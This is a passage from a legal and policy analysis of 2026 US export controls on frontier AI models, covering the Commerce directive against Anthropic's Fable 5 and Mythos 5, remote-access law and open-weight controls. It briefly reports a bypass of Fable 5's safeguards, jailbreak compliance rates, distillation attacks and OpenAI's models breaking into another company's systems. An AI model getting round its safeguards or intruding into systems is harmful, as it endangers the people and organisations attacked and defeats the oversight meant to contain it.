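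This definition is narrower than the one in the order, which has no exception for open-weight models. If an open model and a closed one got the same score on the NSA's tests, only the closed one would be covered. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which also relied on people familiar with the policy, reported the same exemption and noted that open models did not yet match the top US models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an industry adviser, Joseph Hoefer, who calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never suited to Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. That is a fair description of a voluntary scheme, but it means the scheme cannot serve as a general test of which models are dangerous.

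CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. In mid-October, the public still did not know which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, in which he argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". He cites the Commerce Department's restriction of Anthropic's models ten days after the order, and OpenAI's decision to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved it in July. He calls the export restriction a contradiction of the order, in which Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. This goes too far, because the clause only prevents officials from using that section as a basis for licensing, and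 another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. His practical complaint is stronger, because a developer that declines a voluntary review knows that the Commerce Department can restrict its models by letter.

Officials based the letter to Anthropic on a report that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, not on the new tests. Forecast International's analyst thought the benchmarking process was almost certainly unfinished on 12 June, and quoted the journalist Shakeel Hashim's observation that the directive was not based on formal testing or agreed thresholds.

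### A temporary list entry

BIS could set a public standard without writing a permanent entry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests using ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. The firm says BIS could publish the technical parameters of concern there once it has identified them, so that all developers know which models are covered.

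The Y in the code stands for the type of item, so software would go under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. BIS created the category in 2012 for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent entry. Exporters need a licence for every destination except Canada, and officials review applications case by case. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item elsewhere on the list. BIS has already used the category for a form of AI, listing certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images in January 2020.

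For frontier weights, the short life of an entry could be an advantage, since BIS would have to review the threshold every year. A published entry would also apply equally to all developers, unlike a private letter to one company. But BIS would still have to choose what to measure. It could not simply adopt the NSA's secret threshold, because exporters normally classify their own products. BIS could publish the type of test and keep the questions secret, or rule on each model itself. Either way, a developer would not know whether its weights needed a licence until the government told it.

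### What the tests say about military value

Governments usually classify an item as military by its design, regardless of who buys it. General-purpose models are not specially designed for war, but armed forces want them. The Center for American Progress critique notes that OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the US Defense Department's classified systems, and HSF Kramer reports that the department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". The military benefits that Bureau of Industry and Security officials described in 2025 included faster planning and better logistics, which civilian businesses such as supermarket chains also want.

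A design test would catch a model that a developer had fine-tuned on targeting data but miss the general-purpose model it started from. An army could import the general-purpose weights and do the fine-tuning itself, so officials would see only a civilian product at the time of export.

Compute and size are no better guides to military value, since they indicate at most how capable a model is in general. High scores on biological or nuclear tests are better evidence of what a terrorist group could gain from a model than of what it would add for the armed forces of a state that already has weapons laboratories. Cyber tests come closest to measuring military value, because armed forces and intelligence services attack computer networks and a model that writes working exploits would help them. But defenders need the same skill to find and fix their own flaws. In the June order, Trump told officials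 to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including, where appropriate, the covered frontier models that the NSA's test identifies as risky.

Some US rules address military use directly, based on who receives the export. Mayer Brown reports that the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users and uses in countries such as China and Russia. That rule can apply to an ordinary commercial model if there is an unacceptable risk that the model will reach a foreign military intelligence service. The rule contains no technical threshold, so officials still have to decide which models would give such a service enough of an advantage to justify a licence requirement.

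## Whether access to a hosted model is an export: the June 2026 directive

Deciding which models to control does not settle which transactions need a licence. Until June 2026, US policy on frontier models dealt with copies of the weights, such as a file that a developer stores on a server in London. That month the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two models that customers reached only over the internet, without receiving the weights. The department withdrew the requirement after 18 days, and a customer that had sued dropped its case before a judge ruled. It is still unclear whether querying a hosted model from abroad counts as an export under US law.

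### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It offered Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The letter's main sentence, quoted in a Bloomberg report republished by NewsTimes (2026), required Anthropic until further notice to apply for a licence before it sent either model to any country or provided it to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement also covered re-exports, transfers within a foreign country and deemed exports. The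 company faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

US citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and announced that night that it was switching off both models for every customer, including Americans.

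Lutnick eased the restriction in a second letter on 26 June. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The restriction on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations at any time. Officials had therefore released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, first. That makes sense if they were relying on who the users were, since the listed organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States.

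Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that in more than 99 per cent of cases it blocked the technique Amazon had found. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick publicly explained the withdrawal by saying that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

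The withdrawal came with conditions, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the customer that sued. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, but he did not define what would count as either. In mid-July the specific terms of the commitments were still secret.

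### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Because they are interim, the department can impose them before it finishes writing a regulation.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned this ground in a letter on 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify a technology as emerging and, if not, on what basis it had skipped the process. The department can hardly have completed that process for two models that were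 three days old. Its best answer may be that BIS asked in 2018 for public comments on AI as an emerging technology, but that notice listed broad fields such as neural networks and did not settle on anything to control.

The other ground is section 744.22 of the EAR, the rule on military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It covers any item subject to the EAR, so Commerce did not need a control list entry for the two models. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which carries a Reuters report, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach such users. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

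Lutnick applied this provision to every country and every foreign person, so a rule about Chinese and Russian spies also covered a Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 to summarise contracts. There is a reasonable argument for going beyond the named countries. Anyone could open a Fable 5 account, Anthropic could not check nationality, and a military intelligence service would probably use a front company or a false location. If BIS had blocked only Chinese and Russian customers, it would have missed those who lied about who they were. The argument is much weaker for known companies in allied countries, and weakest for Anthropic's own engineers. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the risk finding a factual basis in the public record, but calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented.

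Commerce has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered almost everyone outside the United States and many people inside it.

Neither ground makes using a hosted model an export. Section 4817 and section 744.22 both concern licences for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If answering a customer's prompt involves none of these, Anthropic had nothing to license, however serious the risk.

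### Whether a reply releases technology

Lutnick's letter covered both ordinary exports, in which an item leaves the United States, and deemed exports, which depend on a release of technology or source code.

If an architect in Lyon asks Fable 5 to check a building schedule, the prompt goes to a server, which runs the model and sends back a few paragraphs of text. The weights, architecture and source code stay on the server. To call this an export, Commerce has to show either that the text is itself controlled technology or that it releases the technology inside the model.

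The two models may not count as technology, which the statute defines as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not name any item for which the models are necessary. The firm also says this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Even if the model is technology, BIS has defined "release" narrowly. It explained in a 2016 final rule that a foreign person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. The inspection has to reveal the technology. A visitor who walks past a controlled machine in a factory learns that it exists, but not how to build it. The architect in Lyon learns even less about Fable 5, because its replies contain nothing about the values of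 its weights.

Commerce never had to defend its theory in court, so the Harvard Law Review essay reconstructs its likely argument, which rests on distillation. If a competitor can use enough of a model's replies to train another model with much of the same ability, access to the replies may be equivalent to access to the technology. Anthropic has given this argument some support by complaining that the Chinese developer DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted its models' capabilities through systematic querying.

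The essay replies that under the 2016 rule, the possibility of extraction is only potential access. It adds that the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's reply a release.

Commerce could answer that the comparison is limited because developers distil models routinely, while reverse-engineering a large program is slow and often fails. The exclusion also applies only inside the United States, and a company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software. The comparison therefore supports access by foreign users in Boston more directly than access by foreign users in Lyon.

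The distillation argument has another weakness that seems more serious. Distillation takes a very large number of queries, so the argument is strongest against a company that sends millions of them from coordinated accounts, but Lutnick's letter applied from the first prompt. A limit on bulk querying would have addressed distillation directly, but Lutnick's stated concern was military intelligence, and a failure of safeguards triggered the letter.

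On access by users abroad, the best evidence against Commerce's position is BIS's own advice. Mayer Brown cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS can change its position, because an advisory opinion answers one enquirer and is not a regulation. But it had not announced a change, and even the AI Diffusion Rule had not restricted API access.

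Commerce could avoid the problem of release by treating the model's replies themselves as technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests that some replies may be information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. A foreign customer plainly receives the reply, so if it contains working attack code of a controlled kind, the provider may have exported it. This seems to be the soundest theory for a control on model use, but it covers only particular replies, whereas Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to stop the dangerous replies.

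| Transaction | What the foreign person receives | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends weights to a company abroad | A copy of the weights | An export |
| A foreign engineer at a US developer opens the weights file | The weights | Probably a deemed export |
| A foreign customer asks for help with a building schedule | Text unrelated to controlled items | Not an export under BIS's earlier advice |
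| A foreign customer obtains controlled attack code | Text that may itself be controlled technology | Possibly an export of that text |

Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export control law. For a hosted model, a control on weights would apply mainly to the developer's own staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. In the short term it could bar the researchers needed to fix a security problem, and over time it would make it hard for US laboratories to hire abroad. Lutnick seems to have recognised this problem, since his second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5. The first part of the directive he gave up was therefore the one with the firmest legal footing.

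Anthropic also had a possible defence in the EAR's exception for published material, which the Harvard Law Review essay calls a plausible way out. On its face the exception does not fit, because the public could use Fable 5 but nobody could download it. But if Commerce wins its argument that each reply releases the model's technology, then a service open to anyone with an account has arguably published that technology, and published technology is outside the EAR. Commerce could reply that an account with terms of use is not unrestricted publication. The defence would not help with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

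Sanctions law, which the Treasury Department administers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, already restricts some cloud services to Russia. The essay concludes that it would have been an even weaker basis for the directive than the one the government used. Congress has barred the use of that Act to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. A related emergency order on communications technology was written to keep foreign products out of US networks, not to restrict exports of US products. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

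### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a law that would remove most of this difficulty. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill tracker. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025 because the Export Control Reform Act does not explicitly address remote access, according to Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

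Supporters talk mainly about chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, describes a loophole that lets foreign adversaries use American chips they cannot buy through the cloud. The House text of U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* is broader. It defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to access any item under US export jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

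A hosted model probably fits this definition. Weights on a server in Oregon are an item under US jurisdiction, and a customer in Lyon who sends a prompt is using them from abroad. Because the test is access and not release, nobody would have to decide whether the reply reveals anything. A query to the same server from a foreign student in Boston would also count. A company could still argue that its customers have access to a service and not to the weights, but that would be harder to argue than under present law.

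The bill would also change the power that Commerce used in June. Section 4813(a)(15), which the four House members asked Lutnick about, lets Commerce notify an individual company that it needs a licence to export. The bill would add remote access to that provision, so Commerce could restrict the use of a model by private letter without calling that use an export.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now, since the House would otherwise have had no need to pass it. The bill is some evidence of this, but courts usually give little weight to bills Congress has not enacted, and legislators sometimes write a law to clarify a power an agency already has.

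If the Act had been in force in June, it would have answered the objection about exports but not the complaints about process. The Secretary would not have to publish a standard for determining that a model poses a serious risk. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access but would not need their approval, and a letter to one company may not count as a regulation. The Senate referred the House bill to its Banking Committee and has not passed it. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

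### The case for and against the directive

The general intelligence risk was real. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, which makes it attractive to attackers. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so a method that removed all of its cyber safeguards would have given those abilities to anyone with an account.

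Commerce also needed to act quickly, and an is-informed letter takes effect at once, while a regulation takes months. The government said the letter was a last resort, because officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had not agreed. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened the defences of its national security agencies, which might take a few weeks.

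The evidence for the particular alarm is much weaker. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one case in which Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, and more than 120 had signed by the time PYMNTS published *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. David Sacks, formerly in charge of AI policy at the White House, maintained that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government has published nothing that would let outsiders check his claim.

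The licence requirement was also a poor fit for the danger officials described. They were worried about what a user could do with the model, but the requirement depended on the user's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the same bypass while a hospital in Denmark lost access. The directive worked as a security measure only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written. The classifier that ended the dispute applied to all users regardless of nationality.

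The most damaging criticism is the lack of a public standard. The four House members asked what criteria Commerce had applied, whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. Commerce answered none of these questions in the published terms of its June letters, so a developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment could not tell what to change. Anthropic's statement of 12 June supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) similarly argues for a standard evaluation process with proportionate remedies.

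Critics also asked why Commerce had chosen one firm. Anthropic had refused earlier in the year to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrating the directive. A less suspicious explanation is that officials had received a report about Fable 5 but not about its rivals. They did ask OpenAI two weeks later to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, but did not send it a similar letter. The public record does not show which explanation is right, and a published standard would have made the question much easier to answer.

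Allied governments and companies lost access along with everyone else, and had to wait longer to get it back because the exemption of 26 June went to US organisations. In the opinion article *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. He allows that the directive may have been a legitimate response to a security concern or a disproportionate one. His reading of the motive is plausible, given that American customers lost the models at the same time. But whatever the motive, the episode showed that a European hospital or bank that depends on a hosted US model can lose it in an evening.

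### The lawsuit and later steps

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement. The company argued that the directive exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the models' outputs are informational materials, which Congress has protected from sanctions.

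These claims were difficult for a customer to bring because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from ordinary judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The directive lasted 18 days, less time than most courts would need to rule on it. Spencer Fane now advises companies to plan for the sudden loss of a model in their contracts and to require suppliers to give notice of any pending export restriction.

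Several members of Congress have since tried to give the government express power to restrict AI models. House members introduced a bill in July that would authorise it to shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. They were responding to OpenAI's models breaking into another company's systems. Rep. Ted Lieu had signed the June letter questioning Commerce's authority, and in August his office published *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). These positions are consistent, because a member can want the government to have this power and still object to Commerce claiming it under a rule about military intelligence. In late August, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported an effort to add model containment provisions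 to another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was awaiting committee consideration.

Other members addressed distillation separately in a bipartisan October bill that would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidance against it (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance would help developers detect and block bulk querying without requiring anyone to decide whether a single reply is an export.

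BIS took a more cautious legal approach in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. It used the end-use control that Morrison Foerster describes rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export of the chip. The licence requirement applies to hardware that someone has to ship, so BIS did not need the theory it had relied on in June. With a hosted model, there is no comparable shipment to license unless the developer moves the weights.

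## Published weights and what export control can still reach

Publishing a model's weights ends US export control over them, because information that the public can freely obtain falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A developer may need a licence to send closed weights to one foreign company, but not to post the same file publicly. This matters more as open-weight models improve, and the best are now only months behind the best closed models. To limit what an army or a criminal group does with an open model, officials have to control something other than the weights. The US government tried this in November 2026 with a rule on renting AI chips.

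### The exclusion for published information

Under the exclusion in section 734.7 of the EAR (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include subscriptions open to any buyer, public libraries, open conferences and posting on a public website. A developer that puts weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, has therefore published them, provided that anyone may download the file and pass it on. The EAR then no longer apply to the file, so a French student or a Chinese military laboratory can download it without a licence.

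Some open-weight releases may not meet this condition. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's note on the AI Diffusion Rule, said that many open-weight models would escape ECCN 4E091 "depending on the terms of their license". The MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute a file. Meta's licences for its Llama models forbade military use and made very large companies ask for separate permission. Those terms mainly restrict how people use the weights rather than who may have them, so Llama probably counts as published. A developer that approves each applicant and forbids them to share the weights has probably not published them, even if it calls the model open. BIS never enforced the entry, so nobody had to settle which licence terms count as publication.

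The exclusion can also apply before publication. It covers datasets, algorithms and any other "representation of knowledge" that someone sends to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the sender intends the material to become public once a journal or conference accepts it. A laboratory writing a paper about its new open model could therefore argue that it may share the weights with a foreign university weeks before release.

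Publishing a model's weights takes only those weights outside the EAR. If a US company downloads an open model, trains it further on its own data and keeps the result private, the new weights are subject to the EAR. Since BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, no entry on the Commerce Control List describes them, so the company would normally need a licence to export them only for a forbidden end user or end use.

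### What a licence to publish would require

BIS wrote the exclusion for published information and could change it. Section 734.7 already keeps two kinds of published material under the EAR, some encryption software and some files for making firearms. The firearms exception is the closer parallel for weights. A file stays under control after someone posts it online if it is "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer that will make the frame or receiver of a gun. Model weights are more like such a file, since a computer can load and run them, while a paper describing a model's architecture is more like a book on gunsmithing, which an author can publish freely.

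A drafter could copy this pattern and add a paragraph saying that weights above some threshold remain subject to the EAR after publication. BIS would also need a new list entry, without the exemption for published weights that ECCN 4E091 contained. It would need a rule that posting a file for download is an export, because a developer in California that uploads weights to a server in Virginia sends nothing across a border. BIS has such a rule for encryption software.

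Licence officials would then have to treat each public release as an export to the most restricted country whose residents could download the file. They normally ask where an item is going and who will receive it, but a public release goes everywhere and has no named recipient. Country groups, favoured partners and security conditions for data centres would have no role. Officials would be approving or refusing the model itself, a kind of decision the White House left out of its August 2026 framework when it exempted open models from pre-release review.

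A rule that keeps a published file under the EAR also covers every copy. A student in Ohio who emailed the weights to a friend in Toronto would need a licence, and so might the friend before sending them to someone in Lisbon. BIS could not enforce this against millions of people. The only workable version is probably a licence exception for everyone except the first publisher, which would reduce the control to a single check before release. If BIS later regretted approving a release, it could do almost nothing about the copies.

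Weights published by foreign developers are harder to control. BIS could revive the foreign direct product rule for weights, under which a model trained abroad on US-controlled chips came under US law. If BIS also dropped the exclusion for published weights, a Chinese open model trained on such chips would be a controlled item everywhere, and an American cloud company would need a licence to copy it to a server in Frankfurt. The Chinese developer could ignore the rule, so the burden would fall on companies that obey US law. American developers could also challenge the controls under the First Amendment. It is unclear whether weights are speech, but Vagle argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections regardless.

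### Who releases the strongest open models, and how far behind they are

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says these models cost less than the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not assume that China will keep releasing them. Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech, and Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

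The clearest estimate of the gap comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Hedlin reports its finding in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, drew a looser conclusion from Kimi K3, writing that the gap "may be measured in quarters rather than years". The two estimates roughly agree, although the institute measured only cyber skills and the think tank was generalising from one strong model. Hedlin writes that the overall gap is narrowing.

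Any such estimate is uncertain. The institute published its figure in the month that Moonshot planned to release K3's weights, so it may not reflect that model, and closed developers have released new models since. The gap can also differ between skills. An open model may match a closed one on a familiar programming test but fall well short on a long task that nobody used in training. Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, matched Fable 5 on the one exploit behind the June directive, but that is little evidence of how the two models compare in general.

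Even a rough estimate of the lag shows how long a control on closed weights can work. If the four-to-seven-month lag applied to Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, an open model with similar cyber skills would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. A perfectly enforced licence requirement would have kept the capability from a foreign intelligence service for about four to seven months. Defenders could use that time to repair software, but they would have less of it if the gap keeps narrowing.

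### The case for leaving open weights free

The US government has favoured open weights since July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to release them. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on 5 August 2025 that a year earlier "policymakers in DC were debating a ban on open weight models". Export Compliance Daily interpreted his post as US opposition to export controls on these models (*White House Official*, 2025).

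Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter of 24 July 2026, is industry's fullest statement on open weights. More than 230 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Palantir. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they keep their strongest models closed. Anthropic is not among the signatories. The signatories write that open weights let small companies, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers keep data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. They ask policymakers to fund shared datasets and testing tools, give researchers more access to computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive work abroad.

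The letter's signatories accept the central objection, that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find flaws and rehearse attacks. They also argue that outside researchers can examine open models in ways that closed models do not allow, that closed models can also be breached and misused, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

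The June directive strengthened this last argument. Customers running an open model on their own servers kept it when Anthropic switched off Fable 5. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes how competitors used the episode. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Palantir, a US defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open weights so that they could "control their fate". A strict control on closed models can therefore push foreign customers towards models that export licensing does not cover.

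The defence argument is weaker where the attacker benefits more than the defender. Both get the same weights, but a company using an open model can take weeks to repair its systems, while an attacker can start at once with no supplier monitoring them. The signatories also have a commercial interest, since chipmakers and cloud companies earn money when customers run open models.

Other opponents question whether controls would work. An essay in Just Security against blanket bans on software exports predicts that attempts to keep public information from particular actors will be "porous and ineffective". It recommends judging the risk of each model and choosing a suitable way to release it. A government could still decide that a very dangerous model should stay closed, but the decision would apply to every recipient, which suits published weights better than a list of countries does. The International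 Center for Law & Economics objects that Washington chose the wrong target in July. By the government's own account, the misconduct involved fraudulent access to APIs and smuggled chips, and neither depends on whether anyone publishes the resulting weights.

### The case for restriction

The case for restriction begins with the loss of control that the industry letter admits. Hedlin adds that users can often easily remove an open model's protections. He wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority rather than ban open weights, because otherwise most of the world will build on Chinese models.

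In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test. This is a serious finding for businesses that offer such a model to customers, but it is weaker evidence about armies and organised criminals, who would train the safeguards away however strong they were. The American models were protected partly because outsiders could not retrain them in this way.

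Military use of open weights has already happened. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but once it had published the weights, it had no practical way to enforce the prohibition. The strongest open models are now Chinese, so a US ban on American releases would deprive the Chinese army of little.

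The newest argument is that open weights can give other countries access to American capabilities. When Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, Kratsios accused the company of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology", according to Lawfare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign parties to which exporters may not send US items without a licence. If the accusation is right, publishing K3 gave everyone capabilities that the original developers had chosen to keep closed. The industry letter's signatories accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but want narrow legal remedies because developers routinely use distillation on models they are allowed to copy.

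An article in Tech Policy Press makes the most practical case for a ban, arguing that the government's risk review should cover open models and that the United States should outlaw any that fail. Most people get open weights from Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, all of which US law can reach. A ban would not erase existing copies, but it would make a dangerous model as unattractive to ordinary companies as any other illegal service. The article accepts that foreign data centres and customers outside US jurisdiction remain a problem.

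The ban would probably deter ordinary companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect. It would not help much with the users who worried BIS in 2025, because a foreign military laboratory can download a Chinese model from a Chinese server, and a criminal group can get the file through peer-to-peer sharing. The ban would work best on the least dangerous users, though it could still reduce careless use and the number of poorly secured copies that attackers find and exploit.

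### Chips, clouds, hosts and services

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints, the steps that a user cannot avoid and a government can reach. The possible chokepoints for an open model are the many advanced chips needed to train it, the storage and distribution of the file, the hardware needed to run it, whether owned or rented from a cloud company, and the skilled people sometimes needed to adapt it.

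The record of past export controls gives some reason to look at hardware first. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on intangible goods such as software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Chips are physical goods that have to be made in a factory and shipped.

Running a published model takes little hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 13 chips can hold the weights, and 16, in two ordinary servers, leave room for the working data. No plausible licensing system will keep 16 chips away from a large state. Chip controls can still limit how many copies of a model an army runs at once and how many chips a developer has for training the next one. Their main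 effect on open weights therefore comes before publication, by weakening or delaying the future models of restricted developers.

The Trump administration was reportedly weighing both an Entity List designation for Moonshot and an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to another Lawfare article. A designation would restrict what suppliers may send to Moonshot, such as chips or software, but it would not stop an American company from downloading K3, because that is not an export to Moonshot. Liability for hosting would apply to the American company directly, but BIS could not easily impose it under the EAR while published weights remain outside those regulations, so the government would need some other legal authority.

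The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, might let export controls reach some uses of published weights. Statutory language in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines a cloud infrastructure service to include managed services that let a customer train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. A US cloud company that ran an open model for a foreign customer would fit that description even though the weights were public, because the control would apply to the service.

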